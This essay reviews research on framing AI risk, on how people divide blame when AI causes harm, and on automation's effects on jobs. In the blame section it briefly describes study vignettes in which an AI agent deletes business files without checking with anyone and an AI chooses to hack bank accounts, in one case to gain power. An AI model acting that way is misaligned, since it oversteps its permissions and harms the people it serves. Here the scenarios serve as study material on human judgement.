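In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw a different set of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

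Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and they wrote the paper to recommend a strategy. They want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious wish to find that people don't respond to messages about it. But they also argue from psychology that such messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death and struggle with abstract dangers. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average considerably, as a single line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

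Inequality is the most relevant theme for comparing villains with systems because it describes a harm that is spread through society and needs no villain. Messages about it tended to be among the least persuasive. Jobs ranked first, although job losses can be spread just as widely. Harm to children ranked second, and it often involves one chatbot and one child, which is closer to a villain story. Neither the presence of a villain nor the timing of the harm explains this ranking. People seem to have responded to dangers they could imagine affecting their own families, as Trippenbach and colleagues also conclude.

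People can be moved by a message about jobs without seeing a political problem. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Iyengar found that television stories about individuals encouraged this kind of thinking, and the focus groups suggest that it can also occur without a villain on the screen.

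The message test can't show whether distraction occurs, because it didn't measure whether reading about extinction reduced people's interest in jobs as an issue. It does make one version of the distraction hypothesis less plausible, because if messages about extinction are the least compelling, they are unlikely to draw attention away from more familiar worries.

### Stories that widened the list

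Stories can also make people think of more harms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to fill in a form about an AI health tool, including how it might help or hurt its users. One group first read short AI-generated stories about benefits and harms, another first discussed such stories with simulated experts, and a control group went straight to the form. The researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types.

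In the control group, three types of harm made up 79% of the answers: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. People who had discussed the stories gave a much wider range of answers. Only they mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence that technology makes easier.

Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy, a number that grows as answers become more varied and more evenly distributed:

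H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into harm type i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the types. H is 0 if everyone names the same type, 1 if half of the answers concern privacy and half concern health, and about 4.09, its maximum, if the answers fall equally into all 17 types. The control group scored 2.33, the group that only read stories scored 2.93, and the group that also discussed them scored 3.70. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common harm types that would produce the same score, which is about 5 for the control group, nearly 8 for the readers, and 13 for those who also had a discussion.

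The experiment was small, and most participants had technical backgrounds. The two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact scores are uncertain. People can also be expected to name more harms after reading about harms, and some participants may have just repeated what they had read. The discussion raised the score more than the stories alone did, so the experiment is partly evidence that talking to someone changes people's answers.

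Still, the experiment shows that vivid stories don't necessarily narrow people's view of technology. Its stories placed an AI tool among patients, doctors and carers, where harm could come from a cultural misunderstanding or a bad clinical decision, whereas the threat in *The Terminator* is a killer robot. Zhao and colleagues could have tested whether that kind of story narrows the list by including a group that read about a murderous medical robot.

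### Testing the villain

None of these experiments changed the villain while keeping the time horizon fixed. To do that, researchers could take the two versions of the wrongful-debt story, one with a rogue program and one with several organisations, and set each of them both today and in 2045:

| | Today | In 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Villain** | A rogue program sends out false demands for money | The same, set in 2045 |
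| **System** | A ministry, an agency and a contractor make decisions that together produce the false demands | The same, set in 2045 |

Each version should describe the same number of victims and the same debts, and be equally long and vivid. A fifth group would read something unrelated. Researchers could use Cheng and colleagues' pronoun score to check that only the villain versions personify the program.

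Participants would first list, in their own words, the harms from automation that worry them. They would then divide 100 points of concern among several dangers that the story did not mention, such as biased hiring software, power cuts and human extinction. Unlike rating scales, this would require them to trade one concern off against another. Questions about the debts, including who should repay them, would come last so that they couldn't influence the other answers. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

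If stories about villains distract people from distributed harms, people who read about the rogue program should give fewer points to harms such as biased hiring software than people who read about the ministry, whether the story is set today or in 2045. If only the date makes a difference, the critics have mistaken an effect of distance in time for an effect of villains. With about 3,100 people across the four versions, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between villain and system, a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting a change of the same size in that difference between the stories set today and those set in 2045 would take about 12,500 people, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their studies.

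Researchers can't control which films people grow up watching, but they could study longer exposure by recruiting adults who have never seen the *Terminator* films and randomly assigning some of them to watch the series over several months. Others would watch dramas about failing institutions, such as *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, or films unrelated to technology. Everyone would answer the same questions before they started watching and three months after they finished.

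## Whom people blame when a machine does harm

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait it promoted as "not the product of a human mind", for $432,500, against an original estimate of $10,000. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, had selected the image from an AI system's output, printed it and put it up for sale. The code was apparently a lightly modified version of a program posted online by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, who received none of the money.

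In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues used the case for an early test of blame displacement. Participants read about a similar artwork. In one version a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in another the AI was the artist. The work either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

Presenting the AI as an artist moved responsibility from the human artist to the AI, as critics of personification would expect. But it did not excuse everyone behind the machine, because participants also gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. They did the same when they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved.

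Wording alone may not explain the result, because the AI artist also made more decisions than the AI tool. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of what the machine did.

### Taking the AI off the list

An AI system cannot compensate anyone, so if jurors think one is partly at fault for an injury, its share of the fault has to go to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and tracked where that share went.

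Each participant judged two of four cases. In the first, a scammer faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice. In the second, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from a chatbot. In the third, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI agent deleted business files. Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which people are at fault if they were careless, the harm would not have happened without their carelessness, and the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer (the company offering the AI) and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again.

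Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. One of them gave the AI agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave it 35% but added that it could only do what the deployer's settings allowed.

Three people who judged the manuscript case first divided the blame the same way, giving 10 to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Once the AI was off the list, they revised these figures in very different ways.

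| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

Absolute leakage is the total increase in the victim's and user's shares. It is zero if the deployer takes over all of the AI's fault, as P167 decided. For P033 it is:

(25 − 10) + (45 − 35) = 25 points

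That is more than the 15 points the AI had to begin with, because P033 also took 10 points off the deployer.

Proportional leakage allows for the fact that everyone's share must grow when one party leaves. The three remaining shares add up to 85, so multiplying each by 100/85 brings the total back to 100 and keeps their ratios the same. This gives the victim 11.8, the deployer 47.1 and the user 41.2, which is almost exactly what P099 chose. P033 went well beyond it:

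(25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2) ≈ 17 points

Such changes can cost the victim money. If a court reduces $100,000 in damages by the victim's share of the fault, P167's victim could recover $90,000 and P033's only $75,000.

Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), the share of the victim, the user or both then rose by more than a small rounding allowance, so the deployer had usually not absorbed all of the AI's fault. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or user took on more fault than proportional rescaling would have given them. The second count excludes two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because the other parties' shares had no ratios to preserve.

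The 73% figure counts any fault the deployer does not take over as leakage, which is debatable. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, the researchers deliberately gave the deployer no part in causing the harm, so a juror could reasonably refuse to blame the deployer. But those cases account for only about 25 of the 97 judgments. Even if fault leaked in all of them, it also leaked in at least 46 of the other 72.

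The 27% figure does not depend on that standard, but nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds simply because they reread the case. The survey did remind them of their earlier answers, so they probably had not just forgotten them. The 26 judgments are also only about 7% of the 389 that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. Blame does seem to shift from machines to victims and users, but most people in this experiment did not blame the machine in the first place.

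### Blame without a mind

If personification causes people to blame machines, people who see more of a mind in AI should blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking participants how much the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves, and how much those systems could feel pain and pleasure. Ratings of planning and self-control had a correlation of 0.12 with how much fault participants assigned to the AI, and ratings of feeling had a correlation of 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both results are compatible with no relationship, and the data rule out a moderate one. This counts against a simple version of the personification account.

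In a separate study, Epstein and colleagues found a stronger correlation, about 0.50, between seeing the AI as humanlike and holding it responsible when the artwork broke the law. They asked about the AI in the story, whereas the mock jurors rated AI systems from their own lives, which may have seemed quite unlike one that deletes a company's files. However, Epstein's participants assigned responsibility before they rated how humanlike the AI was, so some may have described it as more humanlike to justify blaming it.

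People can want to punish a machine that they think is barely aware. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans stories about harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated an AI program's or robot's awareness at 0.54 on average, but its responsibility at 1.48 and the punishment it deserved at 1.42. They rated a human who did the same thing at 2.34 for responsibility and 2.41 for punishment. Most participants doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy a wish for retribution. Blaming the machine did not stop participants from also blaming others, such as its manufacturer.

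People also pass moral judgment on agents that have no body. In an experiment with 513 people, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told a story in which "Jarvis" decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Participants thought the action about equally wrong in all three versions, and much more wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution. People evidently have no trouble condemning a named organisation that knowingly does harm. Harm may be harder to judge when several organisations contribute to it and each knows only part of what is going on.

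### Who chose to do it

Whether the machine chose the harmful act has a much larger effect on blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 British and American participants that an AI system had hacked bank accounts, and varied how much the AI had decided for itself. Participants rated the AI and its user separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both.

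| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and hacked accounts to get it | 73 | 49 |

On average, people blamed the user nearly 40 points less when the AI chose the method. This large shift is mostly a reasonable response to the facts, since asking for money is not a crime. It would be displaced blame only if the user or the company had made the choice and the story hid that.

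The power-seeking AI in the last row is the closest thing in these experiments to Skynet, but participants blamed it no more than an AI that picked a bad way to carry out an innocent request. They apparently cared that the machine had chosen to break the law, not whether it had ambitions of its own.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. An AI asked a human to make money, and the human chose to hack the accounts. Blame for the human averaged about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. People therefore blame machines, but less than they would blame a person.

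Two more experiments changed who else was in the story. In one, the AI's developer had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they held the user less responsible, especially when the AI had chosen the method. In the other experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When these parts had chosen to hack the accounts, participants' blame ratings for the user averaged 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system.

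That last result is a problem for critics who want writers to stop portraying AI as a single being. Describing the machine as a set of components made it seem less like a character, but participants also blamed the user less. The evidence is weaker than for the figures in the table, because these comparisons are between groups recruited separately, and the later participants were on average about eight years older. It still suggests that a more technical description will not automatically make readers blame people more.

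### The nearest human

When an automated system does harm, people sometimes blame the nearest human operator, even though the operator had little control over what the system did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the operator.

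One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage, which workers were trying to clear when the accident began. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

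Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice for such an emergency. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type, but not yet on that aircraft. French investigators described problems with training and with the information the cockpit gave the crew, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. After the Uber crash in 2018, the local police chief likewise suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault but that its backup driver might face charges.

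"Human error" in such reports usually means an operator's error, although designers and managers make errors too. A news story can therefore avoid blaming a robot and still shift blame away from designers and managers. Advice to put people back into stories about technology will not help if the stories include a pilot or a benefits clerk but leave out the managers who set the conditions. Critics make a related complaint about stories in which robots take jobs.

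Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame. One counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed a computer error. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technician could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. A crumple zone is more likely to form after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation quickly and the operator seems to have been in charge.

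Experiments suggest that working with an AI makes a person seem more responsible for a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

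In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI took 48% of the responsibility, compared with 41% for those who imagined a human colleague. The gap was 9 to 14 points in the later studies, and it appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else. This is surprising, since people usually try to avoid blame and a machine cannot object to being blamed. Participants in the first study still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, but they blamed it less than they would have blamed a human colleague. The AI also received less blame than a human when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles.

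Participants saw the human as freer to act than the AI, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. Differences in how much of a mind they saw in the teammate did not explain the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each team member seemed able to act differently. This explanation fits the bank-hacking results, but the evidence for it is not conclusive, because they measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility and did not vary it. They also did not preregister the studies, all of which concerned bank loans.

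### Different questions, different culprits

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from how researchers asked about blame.

| Study | Who could receive blame | Did the shares have to add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | AI, artist, curator, technologist and the people who supplied training images | Only for money |
| Lima and colleagues | AI or robot, its manufacturer and others linked to it | No |
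| Carro and Lagnado | AI and user, in one study also the developer | No |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | One worker and an AI or a colleague | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Victim, user, deployer and, at first, the AI | Yes |

When participants must divide blame into shares that total 100, any blame they assign to a machine reduces someone else's share. If they rate each party separately, they can blame the machine and the company equally harshly. A finding that people blame AI therefore shows displacement only if they also blame someone else less. Results also depend on which parties participants can blame. They might have assigned the bank worker's extra responsibility to the bank's managers or the software's supplier if the slider had included them. The developer experiment suggests that naming a company would have reduced the worker's share more than the machine's.

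The stories also differed in how much they revealed. When participants knew that the AI had chosen to hack accounts, they blamed it more than they blamed its user. When nobody knew which teammate had made the mistake, participants held the human teammate more responsible if the other teammate was an AI. Both patterns make sense if people blame whoever seems to have been free to choose. A writer can therefore shift blame to a machine by implying that it had more freedom than it did, even without giving it feelings, a face or a malicious plan.

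All the harm in these experiments has already happened, so differences between present and future harm do not confound the results, as they can in most research on AI fears. But every story involves an identifiable machine and only a few people or firms, so none of the studies compares a villain with a distributed harm.

Real verdict forms do not list the AI, so courts resemble the second stage of the mock-juror experiment more than the first. Jurors who privately blame the AI must assign its share of the fault to another party, and the verdict would not show that they had done so. In a final stage, participants also saw what their verdicts would cost each party, and only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that would have changed who paid under the rule they had learned. However, the participants all had university degrees, had passed a test of arithmetic and reading, and decided alone.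 Real jurors hear lawyers argue about who had control and then have to persuade one another. A victim's final loss also depends on liability law, which differs between states.

Voters can be angry with an AI agent, the company that built it and the minister who bought it all at the same time, and they don't have to divide the blame among them as a jury might. Investigations take months, so a politician who wants to protect a department can blame the software or a junior official long before anyone has established who made the decision.

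## Job loss: the robot story and the labour-market record

Many people have read that a robot is coming for their job. The technology journalist Brian Merchant collected such headlines for a 2019 Gizmodo article, including CNN's "Smart robots could soon steal your job" and Gizmodo's own "Robots Are Already Replacing Humans at an Alarming Rate". Merchant admitted that he had written this way too. He objected that robots don't apply for anyone's job, and that managers, not robots, decide that a company spends too much on wages. A headline with the robot as the subject leaves those managers out.

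CNN's headline could instead read "Companies could soon replace you with smart robots to save money". This version keeps the forecast and its timing but makes companies responsible rather than robots. Readers can then ask which companies are planning this, how much they expect to save and whether the robots do the work well. The new headline also drops the word "steal", because an employer who buys a machine is usually acting within the law.

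Merchant thought the usual wording makes automation seem like something people can prepare for but not dispute. He noted that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund used the same wording and mostly recommended better education and some help with retraining. These remedies require workers to adapt but don't address the employer's decision to automate. Some automation also eliminates jobs while making the service worse, and people are less likely to object to it if they think it was inevitable. This is plausible, but Merchant did not test whether rewording a headline changes what readers think.

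### How much choice managers have

Merchant conceded that managers may feel they have no choice, since they answer to shareholders, boards and bosses of their own. He said they are still making decisions, but these pressures matter more than he allowed.

Suppose two delivery companies each pay their office staff £10 million a year, and a new program can do half of the work for £1 million. The first company buys it, saves £4 million and cuts its prices. The second company's manager wants to keep everyone, but may end up dismissing people anyway if customers leave for the cheaper rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of situation in mind when they argued that changing one person's behaviour may barely change the risk.

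Boing Boing's *Stop saying "robots are coming for your job"* (2019) proposed saying "Your boss wants to replace you with a robot" instead. This wording mentions a person, but it also makes the boss the villain in place of the robot, which doesn't fit the second manager in the example, who doesn't want to replace anyone.

Competition puts more pressure on managers over whether to automate than over how they do it. Both delivery companies could leave posts unfilled as people retire instead of dismissing staff, or use part of the savings to shorten everyone's hours. A company with few competitors can also delay automating. A government can require every company to give long notice or pay for retraining, so that no company loses customers by treating its staff well. A fair headline would mention the competitive pressure as well as the manager, perhaps "Companies that keep their staff may lose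 customers to companies that don't", though it would probably attract fewer readers than one about a robot.

### Factory robots

Some of the strongest evidence that machines eliminate jobs concerns actual robots, the mechanical arms that weld and lift in factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Robots spread much faster in some industries than in others, so an area that made cars got more of them than an area that made furniture. If robots eliminate jobs, employment should have done worse in the car-making area.

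American companies might have bought robots when their industry was already in trouble, so simply comparing areas with more and fewer robots could mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which local trouble in America could hardly have caused. They found that each additional robot reduced employment in an area by about six jobs, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by roughly 0.5%.

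Researchers have fairly good grounds in this case for calling the machines a cause of job loss. The estimates combine dismissals with posts that employers never filled, and they also show lower pay. They are less informative about the country as a whole, since cheaper goods from one area can create jobs in another.

In *There's an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It's Just Mostly Invisible*, Merchant described a study which found that workplace automation led to long-term wage losses rather than mass layoffs. He argued that slow losses like this are harder to campaign against than sudden ones. However journalists write about robots, a worker whose pay falls a little further behind each year may never connect the loss with a machine.

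### The young people nobody hired

The effects of generative AI, software that produces text, images and code, are harder to establish. The most closely watched study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could automate their tasks.

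Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 young workers would have become 110, but there were only 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. That gap has grown from 15% in the same calculation with data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

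This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in the highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and overtime.

Neither of the CNN headlines describes this kind of loss, because a graduate who gets no interview has not lost a job to a robot or a boss. The graduate usually cannot find out whether the employer gave the work to software or a senior colleague, or dropped it. Thousands of firms can each leave a few vacancies unfilled without doing anything newsworthy, and the resulting harm is spread across people who cannot tell that they are its victims.

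Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause, though several of their results suggest it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap between the most and least exposed groups also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and could have reduced hiring. But when the researchers allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, is still about 18 percentage points.

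Education is a more serious problem. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to 9 points. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 points to 6, which is compatible with no effect. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Alternatively, the market for graduates may have weakened for another reason, such as the disruption of schooling during the pandemic.

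National data also show a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and hiring.

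The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. But by late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and the gap kept widening for more than three years. AI probably explains part of this, but nobody can yet say how much.

None of this amounts to mass unemployment. Total employment at the firms in the study rose by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) put American unemployment at 4%.

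### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Layoffs are the job losses closest to the story in the headlines, and companies often give the reason themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave, so it would miss almost everything that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

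Goldman Sachs also estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Meanwhile, construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from its normal trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few are likely to suit a graphic designer who has just lost a job.

The monthly figures on announced job cuts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas are a reason to be careful with companies' explanations. Blumenfeld (2026) gives the totals in *Challenger Report*, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives AI's share for November.

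| Month in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | about 21,000 | 28% |

A few large announcements can move the monthly totals of announced job cuts a long way, so the 97% fall between May and October and the recovery a month later do not reflect matching changes in AI's capabilities. The figures record what companies say about their plans, some of which stretch over years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

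A company that has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made it more efficient. It then blames AI for a manager's mistake, much as Merchant feared, though the story comes from the company rather than a journalist. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid a dispute with their staff. The total could therefore be too high or too low.

Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that AI is taking the money for jobs, whether or not it is replacing the jobs themselves. If a company lays off 100 people to pay for computing power, AI spending has caused the layoffs even though no machine does the work those people did. It would be wrong to report that robots took those jobs or that AI was merely an excuse for the cuts.

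Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cites Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, as saying that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. By this test, an insurer that can show which claims its software now handles has a much better case than one that only mentions efficiency.

Executives' statements are generally weak evidence. Merchant, now a journalist-in-residence at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, has warned of a wide gap between their predictions and what happens in workplaces. The predictions have also changed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, notes that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, used to suggest that AI would automate half of entry-level office jobs. Amodei now says it will replace large parts of jobs, changing what employees do. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said he is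 "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse.

People who lose their jobs can suffer for a long time, whatever the true reason for the layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers aged 35 and older were the worst affected, and that finding a job was taking about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the payroll study, in which the same group had the least trouble, because that study concerns who has a job rather than what happens to people who lose one.

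### Call centres

If chatbots replace any workers, call-centre staff should be among the first. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no year-on-year falls since 2009.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots. Its best evidence for a connection comes from middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there moved in line with other office and administrative work. Afterwards, the other work kept growing while call centres stalled or shrank. A general slump in office jobs can't explain the difference, but another change that affected only call centres could.

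A count of workers cannot show whether employers dismissed people or stopped replacing those who left. Revelio Labs found that, among people in the middle-income countries who moved to other work, half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached better-paid work such as technical support or software. A call-centre worker can therefore lose income without being counted as laid off.

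Other evidence seems to contradict these figures. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reported that call-centre employment overseas was still rising quickly, and that the economist Torsten Slok thought AI was helping the industry to expand. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) likewise reported growth in the Philippines, where outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. However, outsourcing includes much more than call centres, and the Philippines could gain work that richer countries lose. The global decline is also small, at about one call-centre worker in twenty from the peak.

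### Blaming foreigners instead of machines

For much of the past few decades, many people hardly blamed machines, though Merchant worried that people blame robots for what managers do. In 2016, the American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey, asked people to name the country's most important problem. Of 3,650 answers, three mentioned automation or technology. That year's presidential election was full of arguments about trade and immigration.

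The same survey suggests that some of the blame for job loss had shifted from automation to immigration and trade. Workers whose occupations experts considered easier to automate were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose new free trade agreements. This was true even after allowing for differences in education, income, party and nationalism, and even among people such as teachers, firefighters and waiters, whose jobs face little competition from imports.

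This is only a correlation, and the estimates of risk were predictions that may be wrong. Workers in occupations that had already automated heavily were no more hostile to immigration than other workers, and were friendlier to trade, perhaps because they had kept their jobs. Blaming trade was also partly justified, since Chinese imports did put some American factory workers out of work.

The political scientist Nicole Wu has studied the same problem with a survey experiment. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) observes that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it, and argues that they try to protect domestic workers by supporting policies against outsiders instead. Someone who does this may know that a machine threatens their job but think the machine is worth having, and so prefer to reduce competition from immigrants. That would be a choice of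 remedy rather than blame displacement, but the two are hard to distinguish in a survey about policies.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether learning about automation makes people less likely to blame foreigners for job loss. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) quotes Zhang as concluding that greater awareness also did not raise support for policies to prepare workers for future technology. Many people may oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to jobs, in which case evidence about automation would give them no reason to change their minds.

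*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, offers an explanation for why machines escape blame. When a company moves a factory abroad, foreigners visibly gain what local workers lose, but no such group gains when the company automates the factory. The paper's evidence, part of it experimental, indicates that job losses to other countries are more useful to populist politicians than job losses to machines.

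The claim about robot villains therefore needs amending when it is applied to job loss. A robot makes a good film villain because it can hunt the heroine, but it makes a poor one in an argument about jobs because it has no wages to spend and no loyalty to a country. In 2016, the blame that drew attention away from automation usually fell on foreign people. That still fits the critics' broader idea that people overlook a system when they have someone to blame, but changing how journalists write about robots would do little about it.

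Most of this evidence comes from before ChatGPT, and opinion has probably changed since. In 2026, far more Americans expected AI to harm jobs than to help them, and warnings about jobs moved people more than warnings about extinction. Companies also now volunteer AI as a reason for layoffs, while factory owners rarely had reason to mention robots. People may have gone from blaming machines too little for lost factory jobs to blaming them too much for some lost office jobs.

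Correctly identifying the cause of job losses matters more for some policies than for others. Unemployment pay helps a dismissed worker equally whether the job went to a machine or to another country, but a tariff won't bring back work that a machine in the same country is doing.

### People who keep their jobs

Automation also changes work for people who keep their jobs, but little of this appears in either the robot story or the employment figures. An article republished by Portside argues that talk of robots taking jobs distracts from the tools companies use to monitor, manage and motivate their staff. In the article, Brian Chen, a lawyer at the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, says employers have always had an incentive to watch and control their workers, and the technology makes this easier.

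Such software can make work harder without anyone intending it. Suppose a call centre's program sets each month's target call length at the previous month's average. The average is six minutes, and staff who take longer get a warning. They hurry, so the average falls to five and a half minutes, which becomes the next target. After a few months, the staff are exhausted and customers get worse help, but the number of jobs and the hourly pay have not changed.

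Responsibility is still easy to assign within one company, because a manager chose the rule and can change it. Responsibility for the harm is spread across companies when competing call centres adopt similar rules and no manager can relax the target without losing contracts. Calling the program a "robot boss" would hide both the manager's role and the pressure from competitors.

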